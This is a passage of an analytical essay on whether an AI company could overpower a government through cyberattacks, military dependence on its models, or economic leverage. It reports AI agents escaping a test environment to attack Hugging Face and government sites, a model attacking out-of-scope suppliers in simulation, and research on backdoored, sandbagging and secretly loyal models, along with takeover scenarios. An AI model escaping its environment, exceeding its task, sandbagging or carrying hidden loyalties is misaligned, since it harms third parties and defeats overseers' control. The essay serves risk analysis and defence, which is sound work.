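| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is a 32-step test attack that runs from exploring a network to taking it over. AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026, and averaged 22 steps across its attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

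AISI reported that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished twice as often as the earlier one, though each had ten attempts, so luck could explain some of the difference. The newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower. That result matters more for the power grid because Cooling Tower involves industrial control systems, which utilities use to run their equipment.

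Neither network had anyone defending it, so AISI spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, which has much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrator control over the part of the network that held the company's research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both of OpenAI's newest models succeeded in every run they completed. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so GPT-6.2 Astra is probably very reliable on this network.

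AI attacks on a test network are also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a real target in several ways. It had automatic protection but no security staff watching for intruders. AISI had turned off one standard Windows defence for technical reasons, and the network was small, with no real users. A setup error also let the models start closer to their target than AISI intended, though without login details, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

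Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He wrote that it also isn't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, in a post quoted by Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it observed. It called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

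AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with hacking, so an ordinary customer might not be able to repeat the results. But a company planning a power grab could switch off the safeguards on its own models.

The company could also spend far more on computing than AISI did. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper on the two earlier ranges, found that each tenfold increase in computing added roughly the same amount to models' progress, with no sign of levelling off.

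In its *Safety overview* (3 September 2026), OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its safety rules. Given the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested the model on current commercial software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy tasks and 30% on medium tasks, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed at most medium tasks, and a company trying to stop an army would face harder ones.

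These abilities are improving fast. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs, was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or less than threefold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

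### When agents attacked real systems

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) also broke into real systems by accident. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a nonprofit research group, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

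Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. If a developer can take days to recognise an attack by its own agents, a government might also struggle to tell whether a company had ordered one.

The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents also probed US government sites over the summer. A Ukrainian news report, UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, lists the Australian health ministry among the targets of agents that left their test environments. In Australia, the agents had reached a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

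These incidents show that agents can reach other organisations' systems without being told to, and that hundreds can work together. The agents probed a government website, but no police force, power company or army is known to have stopped working because of the attacks. The agents weren't trying to cause such a failure, so the incidents are weak evidence of what a deliberate attack could do.

### Why sceptics doubt that hacking can defeat a state

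The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that most damage from hacking is temporary, because the victim repairs its systems. An attacker therefore gains little unless it uses the disruption to do something lasting, usually with physical force. On this view, hacking mostly helps states that are already strong. An AI company could disrupt police communications for a day, but without an army it could do little to take advantage of the disruption.

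Gartzke also explained why hacking makes a poor threat. If a company told the president that it could black out Chicago, he might not believe it without proof, but proof would help the utility find and fix the flaw. A hacker's method may therefore work only once, whereas a missile is still dangerous after a government has seen one fly.

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer argued that many cyberattacks disappoint the people who launch them because attackers want speed, intensity and control, but usually have to sacrifice some of one to get more of another. Hackers have to make the victim's own system do the damage, so they must learn how it works without being noticed. If they hurry, they learn less and make more mistakes. If they try for a larger effect, they are more likely to get caught early or to damage things they meant to leave alone.

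Maschmeyer tested this on Russian operations against Ukraine. In December 2015, after months of preparation, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers, but electricians went to the substations and restored it within hours. A year later, another attack blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The 2017 NotPetya attack was much more intense, but it spread around the world and hit Russian companies too, doing about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate.

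An AI company's cyberattack would need speed, intensity and control together. The company might have only days before a raid, and its attack would have to stop a government without damaging the grid and cables that its own data centres use. It could ease the time pressure by breaking into the government's networks a year early and waiting, but the longer it stayed there, the more chances the government would have to find it.

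### The Viasat attack

Russia's attack on the satellite company Viasat is a good test of both theories because it accompanied an invasion. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used a Viasat satellite. Ukraine's army was among the customers. The attack was well timed, and Russia had an army ready to exploit it.

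Ukraine kept fighting. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first described a huge loss of communications, but later told the journalist Kim Zetter that the effect on the military had been limited because it used the satellite link mainly as a backup to landlines. SpaceX's Starlink terminals began to arrive within days, and Viasat eventually shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

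The attack also spread beyond Ukraine. About 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost remote monitoring, though they kept generating electricity. Russia timed the attack well and its effect was fairly large, but Russia had poor control over who was hit, as Maschmeyer would expect. The disruption was also temporary, as Gartzke would expect, although Russia was able to follow it with tanks.

One attack isn't conclusive evidence, and armies have good reason to hide how badly an attack hurt them. But if a major power couldn't cut off the Ukrainian army's communications with a cyberattack, an AI company in late 2026 probably couldn't keep the US government from contacting a few dozen federal agents.

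### Does AI remove the trade-off?

AI has made attackers faster. In November 2026, the FBI warned about criminals using an AI-driven hacking tool that gained high-level access to some networks in under three hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the tool generates a lot of activity that can alert defenders, though the FBI added that they still have very little time to react. Criminals who only want to steal data can accept being noticed on the way out, but that risk would be unacceptable to a company that wanted to stay hidden inside a government's networks until the decisive moment.

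There is less sign of progress on control. In September 2026 AISI reported that Astra, in a simulation with its cyber safeguards off, attacked software suppliers that were outside its task. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web.

Astra did better in another simulation described in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. It produced 34 serious warnings over 54,218 tasks, while Sol produced 73. A company that needed secrecy would still take a large risk by using agents like these, since one attack on the wrong target could expose the whole plan.

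AI weakens Gartzke's argument about threats. He assumed that usable flaws are scarce, so an attacker who reveals one loses something valuable. If a model can find new flaws overnight for a few hundred dollars, a company could use one to prove its ability and keep the rest in reserve.

An AI company might also gain more from a temporary disruption than the attackers Gartzke had in mind. In Forethought's scenario, AI far beyond any that exists in late 2026 does years of military research in months, so even a short disruption could give the company time to prepare something lasting. Such an AI might also understand a government's networks better than the people who run them, and its cyberattacks could then perhaps be fast, powerful and precise at the same time. No test so far has come close to showing that AI can do this.

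### Can the state repair its systems first?

The same models can help defenders. A state that gets a strong model early can search its own systems for flaws and fix them before anyone attacks. Defenders also know how their systems work and don't have to hide while they look.

In an AISI test on a shared computing system, one frontier model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's work and data for less than £150. The method combined five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed them. Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre is now looking at how to use frontier models across the public sector. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government article, notes, however, that tests on artificial systems give only a limited idea of real-world use.

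Finding a flaw is also easier than repairing it. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* points out that the energy industry still has old equipment never designed to go online. Owners may not be able to update it. Haigh wants organisations to fix weaknesses within hours rather than days, and to take equipment offline if they can't protect it.

A company planning a power grab could give the government an older model and keep the newest for itself. The government would then have to defend itself with whatever rival developers could offer. How well that worked would depend on how far those rivals were behind the company.

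When repairs come too late, a state can often carry on without the computers. In late November 2026 an attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits. Officials took several online services down as a precaution. Payments continued as normal, and the department put an extra 600 people on its telephone lines, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI, but investigators hadn't finished their work and the government hadn't named a culprit, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

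Britain's National Cyber Security Centre counted 80 nationally significant cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, ITPro reported. The police and the army kept working throughout. But a company with thousands of AI agents might attempt 80 attacks in one morning, which would be harder to withstand than 80 spread over a year.

Manual fallbacks also need people who know how to use them. Ukraine could restore its power by hand in 2015 because it still employed electricians who had run the grid that way. A government would save money by replacing those workers with software, but it would then have nobody to send to the substations during an attack.

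### Armies of machines

The hacking worry is strongest for armies that have replaced many soldiers with autonomous weapons and robots. Forethought argues that a group with exclusive access to superhuman hacking could take control of these machines. That would answer Gartzke's main objection by giving the hackers the physical force they lacked. They might not need the whole army, since plotters have won past coups with a few battalions when they could keep the other forces from intervening.

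Soldiers can change sides, but an enemy has to persuade them, and some will refuse. Robots running the same software share its flaws, so an attack that works on one may work on all of them within minutes. A mild example of a fault spreading through shared software came in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The crash grounded flights and disrupted emergency call centres in several US states, including Alaska, where police gave out other telephone numbers to call.

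Buying from several suppliers partly reduces this danger. Suppose an army has 1,000 armed robots and hackers have a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in any one design (both numbers are invented). If all the robots share one design, the hackers have a 10% chance of compromising all 1,000. If there are ten independent designs with 100 robots each, the chance of compromising at least half the robots falls to about 0.16%, or one in 600. But the chance of compromising at least 100 rises to 65%, because the hackers have ten designs to try.

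Whether 100 stolen robots would be enough depends on what the other 900 do. Robots wouldn't stand aside for fear of picking the losing side, so the government could send all 900 against the stolen ones if its orders still reached them.

Disabling a robot is also easier than making it fight for someone else. If hackers only disabled the army's robots, the company would gain no force of its own, and the government could send people instead, as long as it still had enough trained soldiers and police.

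No country has an army made up mostly of autonomous machines in late 2026. Armies use huge numbers of drones, some of which can steer themselves to a target, but people still decide where to send them and make up nearly all of the force. To keep the protection this gives against cyberattacks, a government could limit how many armed machines run the same software and give local commanders a way to switch them off by hand. It would also have to check the software for flaws that the supplier had planted.

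## What if the army and police depend on the company's own models?

An army that uses a company's models installs them on its own computers, so the company doesn't need to hack in. If commanders come to rely on those models, the company might be able to stop the commanders from acting against it, or even use their weapons itself. How much it could do depends on what the army uses the models for and whether the company can still access them after delivery.

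### What soldiers and police use the models for

The US military began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", according to the court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Much of the work was sorting information. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a republished BBC report, reports that the Pentagon used Claude in Maven Smart System, its main platform for organising intelligence, which the software company Palantir runs. Analysts used Maven to search satellite images and drone footage, then had Claude and other language models pick out possible targets. Officials also used the models to help write one-page briefs for their superiors.

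Staff have a chat service called GenAI.mil for unclassified work. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official says staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another says work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with Claude, partly because GenAI.mil can't run agents or connect to an inbox.

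These are all uses for analysis and planning. No military is known to let a frontier model decide by itself whom to kill, and most drones that steer themselves use small, specialised programs, not a model like Claude. The Pentagon's 2023 directive did allow autonomous weapons if commanders could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and senior officials approved the riskier designs. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, claimed in February that federal law and Pentagon policy already bar the use of AI for autonomous weapons, but that overstates the policy.

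Police depend on frontier models even less. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells American police forces Draft One, a tool that drafts an officer's report from the camera's audio. It launched in 2024 with an OpenAI model. If OpenAI withdrew the model, officers would have to go back to writing their own reports, but they could still carry out raids.

### How long did it take to remove Claude?

The Pentagon's effort to get rid of Claude is the best evidence of how much an army can come to depend on one supplier. American forces kept using Claude after President Trump ordered them to stop on 27 February 2026. At first this was allowed, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had set a six-month deadline for ending its use. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the order.

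On 17 March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start replacing the Anthropic products used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Air Force's research laboratory told its contractors to finish removing Anthropic's products by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). The deadline for the whole Pentagon and its contractors was 29 September, according to MeriTalk.

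Accounts conflict over when the military stopped using Claude. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", as Vincent reported. But several people told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran, and as part of Maven, around the end of September. On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Claude, and a spokesperson confirmed it in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Michael had reason to make the switch sound easy, and the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous, so it is hard to know which account of Maven is right.

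If the Pentagon's statement is true, removal took about 220 days from Trump's order. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay shows these models are "not just plug and play". It took so long partly because the Pentagon had no replacement ready. Until the week of Trump's order, Claude was the only frontier model approved for classified work. Michael has since called relying on one model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

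The delay doesn't prove that the army couldn't have fought without Claude. Claude stayed available throughout, so nobody had to find out.

### Switching the model off, or making it worse

A supplier's most obvious means of coercion is to withdraw its service. To do that suddenly, it has to run the model on its own servers or have influence over whoever does. Anthropic had neither kind of control over the versions of Claude on military systems. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic only handed the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, and afterwards it couldn't shut the model down, change it or see what users typed.

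The military would notice a shutdown immediately. It could use another supplier's model or put more people on the work, and the government could use its legal powers against the company. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government that holds a model's weights is safe from a shutdown, because the supplier can't take them back. That is true for the model the government already holds, if it also has the compute to run it. But the company could refuse to supply the next model, which would matter a great deal if that model were much better.

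A contract can also give a supplier influence when it has no technical control. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of their two limits. A general would not want to make that call in the middle of a battle, but he could have ignored the limit because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it.

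Degrading the answers would be harder to notice. If the company runs the model itself, it can substitute a weaker one. If the army has its own copy, the company has to train the model in advance to recognise when it should perform badly. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported something similar in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. The model normally wrote code with severe security flaws 19% of the time, but the rate rose to 27% when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike didn't claim that anyone had planned this, and it may have been a side effect of political training.

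An army could catch such a decline by regularly giving the same tasks to an older model and a rival's model and comparing the results. It could then return to the older version. The comparison works less well for tasks with no clear right answer, and switching back can't repair work already done. Lin noted that contractors had supplied the government with products made using Claude, and any flaws in that code would remain after the Pentagon removed the model.

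### Slanted advice to many officers at once

The company could use its model to mislead every officer who consults it, not just one general, as a disloyal human adviser can. To do this, the company would have to build a slant into the model during training or control the model while officers were using it. Each answer could look reasonable, so the military might notice the slant only if somebody compared many answers or put the same questions to a different model.

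Suppose nine commanders must judge whether a company is attempting a power grab, and each has a 20% chance of getting it wrong. If their mistakes are independent, a majority gets it wrong only about 2% of the time. If all nine follow the same model, and it is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong 20% of the time. These numbers are invented, and the example is for an honest model. A company that slanted the advice on purpose could make the shared mistake much more likely.

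People can absorb a slant without noticing it. In an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, published in 2023, 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. The assistant changed both what those people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Officers would have much more at stake than these participants and know more about their subject, so the effect on them might be smaller.

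A company's most useful lie would probably be about other officers. Naunihal Singh found in Ghana that officers in a coup try to join the side they expect their colleagues to join. If the company used its model to tell each commander that the others were staying out, that could help make it true. But commanders can still phone one another, and a model on an isolated military network would have only the information about the crisis that they gave it.

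### Weapons with a secret loyalty

Secret loyalties in autonomous weapons would be far more dangerous than bad advice, because they would give the company force of its own. The company would have to shape the model's training, get the model or software written by the model into the weapons, and arrange a signal to activate the secret loyalty. Soldiers might notice nothing until the signal came. If enough soldiers remained, they could fight back with other weapons, or cut power to the disloyal ones if those had switches within reach.

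Forethought describes a scenario in which a chief executive first replaces his engineers with AI systems that obey only him. He then tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation does the same to its successors. Eventually the company's AI builds military systems that are also secretly loyal to him.

| Step | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| An executive replaces the engineers with AI that obeys only him | Not shown. Models write a lot of code, but developers still employ human researchers |
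| The AI gives the next model a secret loyalty and no employee notices | Partly shown. Researchers have trained hidden objectives into models, but nobody is known to have hidden a loyalty in a commercial frontier model |
| Each generation passes the loyalty to the next | Not shown. Simpler traits have passed between closely related models |
| The model passes the military's tests | Partly shown. Some hidden behaviour has survived safety training or escaped auditors |
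| The military puts such models in charge of many weapons | Not shown |
| On a signal, the weapons seize power before anyone can stop them | Not shown |

Forethought concedes that researchers today can train only basic, easily discovered deception into models, and that doing so takes a lot of technical work. An executive would therefore have trouble hiding such training from his staff, but he might stop needing them. Military inspectors would also arrive only after AI loyal to him inside the company had spent months learning to pass their tests.

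The early steps would take place inside the company, where outsiders see little. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warned that there appeared to be no rules for models used only by their developers. They proposed limits on which employees can use the most capable internal models, a board to oversee that use, and reports to government agencies about what the models can do.

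Some evidence suggests that one model can pass a trait to another through training data that shows no obvious sign of it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a model a fondness for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. This worked only when both models started from the same base model or very similar ones. A fondness for owls is also a much simpler trait than secret loyalty to a chief executive.

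### Can anyone find a hidden objective?

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) was an early demonstration that safety training can fail to remove hidden behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived the standard safety training of the time, and training the models on examples meant to provoke bad behaviour sometimes taught them to hide it better. Anthropic researchers later found that a simple test of the models' internal activity could predict with high accuracy when they would misbehave, though it might not work on models whose hidden behaviour arose in another way.

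Those researchers knew what they were looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether four teams could find a model's objective without knowing it in advance. They had trained the model to exploit the mistakes of the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the team that could only question the model didn't.

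AI can do some of this auditing too. Later in 2025, Anthropic reported that an AI agent found the same hidden objective in 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the results of many investigations. AuditBench, a collection of 56 models released in 2026, covers a wider range of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalties to a country. In tests on these models, how hard a model was to audit depended heavily on how it had been trained, and those trained more intensively not to confess were harder to catch.

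AISI ran a test closer to the problem of degraded answers. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tasks. A second team couldn't reliably tell which ones. Training on a single correct example could restore those models' full ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

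These experiments don't settle whether an army would catch a disloyal model. The hidden objectives were narrow, and their creators weren't a frontier developer spending years and its full budget on deceiving a government. But the auditors were also small teams with limited time. The results do suggest that access to the weights and training data helps, and that a military that only asks a model questions could miss a lot.

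### What two courts made of the risk

In March, Michael wrote a memo that described most of these dangers. He feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. Two courts considered those fears and reached different results.

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access to its models after deployment. The installed model doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Lin also saw no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

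The D.C. Circuit majority considered what Anthropic could do to the model before handing it over. It noted Anthropic's own statement that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks it objects to, according to ETV Bharat. This statement helped persuade the majority that the Pentagon's fear about Claude's design was reasonable, though the majority didn't find that Anthropic had manipulated the model. It held that Hegseth was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

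Lin's finding about access and Katsas's concern about design can both be right. Lin's finding is good evidence that Anthropic couldn't have switched Claude off or changed it in the middle of the Iran war. It is much weaker evidence against a secret loyalty, because the company would have built that in before delivery and wouldn't need access afterwards.

The judges disagreed more about whether to trust the company and its tests. Lin fairly criticized the government for not explaining why testing before deployment would fail to reveal hidden biases. But the tests she described compare a model's answers with earlier results and human answers, and in Marks's experiment, the team that could only question the model failed.

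### What could a government do about it?

Buying from several suppliers is the easiest protection, and the Pentagon has started to do it. OpenAI, Google and xAI have defence contracts that allow any lawful use. With a second model installed, the military could replace a hostile supplier much faster than it replaced Claude, and it could compare the models' advice. But suppliers may agree with one another. On the day of Trump's order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's limits on military use. Having several suppliers would also help less if one supplier's model were far more capable than the rest, because officers would want to use it and the other models might be unable to detect its deception.

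Isolated networks stop a supplier from shutting a model down remotely or reading what officers ask it, but they don't remove anything the supplier trained into the model. The supplier wouldn't have to send a signal, because a hidden behaviour could start on a certain date or when an officer mentions a certain event, much as the sleeper agent models reacted to the year in their prompts.

Independent audits could find such behaviour if the auditors can inspect the weights and training data and start while the company is still developing the model. Forethought also wants auditors to examine the code used for training. Companies will resist showing outsiders their most valuable secrets. An auditor also needs good AI of its own, which is hard to get if the company under investigation has the best models.

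Human command is the strongest protection against disloyal weapons. If a person has to authorise each attack and can switch the weapon off by hand, a secret loyalty in the software isn't enough to start a coup. In late 2026, FBI agents can still raid an office without using a language model. Human command protects less if officers approve hundreds of suggested targets a day without time to check them, or if a war moves so fast that commanders stop requiring human approval. A government could keep some units that train and fight without AI, though it would have to pay for them every year and accept that they might be worse at fighting a foreign enemy.

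## Could a company become too important to the economy to punish?

A government with loyal soldiers and a good legal case might still leave an AI company alone because shutting it down would hurt too many people. The company could have this protection without hackers or allies in the army, as long as the country couldn't easily do without its models.

### A simple cost comparison

Suppose a government is deciding whether to shut a company down. If it does nothing, its expected loss is the chance of a power grab multiplied by the harm a power grab would do. If it acts, it pays the daily cost of an outage for as many days as it takes to get a substitute working. It should act when:

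chance × harm > daily cost × days

Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials see a 1% chance of a power grab and estimate the harm at $50 trillion, though money is a crude measure of a country's loss of self-government. The expected loss is then $500 billion.

| Days until a substitute works | Outage at $2 billion a day | Outage at $10 billion a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | $10 billion |
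| 30 | $60 billion | $300 billion |
| 220 | $440 billion | $2.2 trillion |
| 365 | $730 billion | $3.65 trillion |

At either daily cost, the government should act against the company if a substitute would work within a month, and hold back if it would take a year. The daily cost changes the decision only for delays in between, such as 220 days, roughly how long the Pentagon took to remove Claude.

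The total cost of losing a company's model is the daily cost multiplied by the number of days it takes to replace it. The number of days matters more in practice because it varies far more. A customer with a rival's model already installed might switch in an hour, while a government that has to build a replacement might need years. A government can also shorten the wait by paying for a second supplier in advance.

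The actual cost would probably be lower than the table's figure, because the easiest work moves first. By mid-June, about halfway through the period for removing Claude, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of the work, according to Fortune (2026). If the daily cost fell steadily to zero over the period, the total would be half the figure in the table.

The result also depends on how likely officials think a power grab is. If they put the chance at 0.1%, the expected loss falls to $50 billion, and with an outage costing $2 billion a day, they should act only if a substitute will work within 25 days. If they put the chance at 50%, the expected loss is $25 trillion, and even the worst outage in the table is worth accepting. Economic importance therefore protects a company mainly while there is doubt about its intentions, and an executive who threatened to switch off his models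 unless the government obeyed him would remove much of that doubt.

Much stronger AI could make losing a company's models far more costly per day. The US economy produces roughly $85 billion a day. If losing one company's models stopped half of that for two years, the loss would be about $31 trillion, enough to deter even a government that saw a 50% chance of a power grab. No company's models are anywhere near that important in late 2026.

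### How much depends on AI companies now?

Anthropic's share offering provides the best public figures. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. They closed that day at about $97, which valued the company at about $1.3 trillion based on its outstanding shares, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

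Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) give figures from Anthropic's filings. American rules require companies to have their yearly accounts audited, but not their accounts for part of a year, so most of the 2026 figures warrant some caution.

| Measure | Figure | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
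| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Mint | Full-year figure, normally audited |
| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | Mint | Part-year figure, no audit required |
| Anthropic's annualised revenue, 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | Khaleej Times | Company's own measure, unaudited |
| Customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year | 11,900 | Khaleej Times | Company's own count, unaudited |
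| Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments | $895.4 billion | Mint | Part-year figure, no audit required |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, October 2026 | $50 billion | The Paypers | From an unnamed source, unaudited |
| Weekly ChatGPT users, October 2025 | 800 million | Sam Altman | OpenAI's own count, now old |

At its current rate of sales, Anthropic's revenue is about $220 million a day. Customers presumably get more from Claude than they pay for it. If an outage cost them ten times what they pay, the damage would be about $2.2 billion a day, close to the lower figure in the cost comparison.

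Many of these customers have no long-term contract and can cut or cancel their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. Five customers provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. Meta, one of the largest, has been looking for ways to use Claude less, according to Khaleej Times. No single model dominates. Among businesses whose spending the expense company Ramp tracks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 13% of AI spending and Anthropic's Claude Fable about 8%.

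The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June was a poor test of how much the economy depends on Anthropic, because the company had released both models only three days earlier and few businesses had had time to build anything important around them. The economy survived, but an outage of every Claude model would do much more harm.

If the government destroyed Anthropic, its suppliers and their lenders would suffer too, because the suppliers have borrowed and built data centres to serve it. Almost all of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments is for compute, and Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that about $70 billion falls due within 12 months. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists $111 billion promised to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the computers. The suppliers could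 probably rent the data centres to other developers as long as compute is scarce, but they might not find takers if the AI boom had ended.

### What falling share prices can do

Before Anthropic's offering, an opinion article at Common Dreams warned that once the company's shares were in the pension and index funds of tens of millions of households, "a vast investor constituency" would fight any attempt to slow AI. For now, those investors own little of Anthropic. The offering covered about 5.8% of the company, a stake worth roughly $95 billion at the first day's close.

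Nvidia is worth about three times as much as Anthropic, and ordinary investors own far more of it. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 amid questions about his personal relationships and the possible diversion of Nvidia's chips to China. Five days later the board indicated it didn't intend to take him back, according to Khaama Press' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention*. The market then had one of its worst weeks since the 2008 financial crisis. Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the board to change its mind, and on 23 November it reinstated Huang. Nvidia's shares rose 31% that day, adding nearly $1 trillion to the company's value.

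Trump told CNBC that the fall in the market had "probably" affected his thinking when he helped Jensen Huang return as Nvidia's CEO, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Trump also owns Nvidia shares. The attorney general had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but Trump helped him return before investigators looking into the chips had finished checking whether the company had endangered national security.

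Nobody suspected Huang of planning to seize power. The sceptic can instead take the same fortnight as evidence of the state's power over companies. The White House needed less than a week to reverse a decision by the board of one of the most valuable companies in the world. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said.

### Musk, Trump and the Dragon spacecraft

Elon Musk and Trump came closer to testing the cost comparison in June 2025. Musk had just left the government and was attacking Trump's tax and spending bill. On 5 June Trump suggested saving money by ending the contracts and subsidies of Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX, his rocket company, would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft "immediately". At the time Dragon was the only American craft regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's alternative had carried a crew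 once, in 2024, and NASA had brought it back empty because it judged that safer.

Musk withdrew the threat that evening, and Trump never carried out his. The administration did review SpaceX's contracts. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that officials found they couldn't drop most of them because the Pentagon and NASA needed the work. Hindustan Times' *How SpaceX Became Embedded in America’s War Machine*, which reprints a later Journal article, makes the stronger claim that officials concluded the government couldn't cancel the military contracts. SpaceX has since won more, including two Space Force contracts worth a combined $6.5 billion.

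Punishing Musk would have meant waiting years for a substitute, while the government's expected loss from leaving him alone was small, because he was insulting the president and not plotting against him. The review is good evidence that a government will put up with a rude supplier it can't replace, but it doesn't show whether the same officials would have tolerated an attempted takeover.

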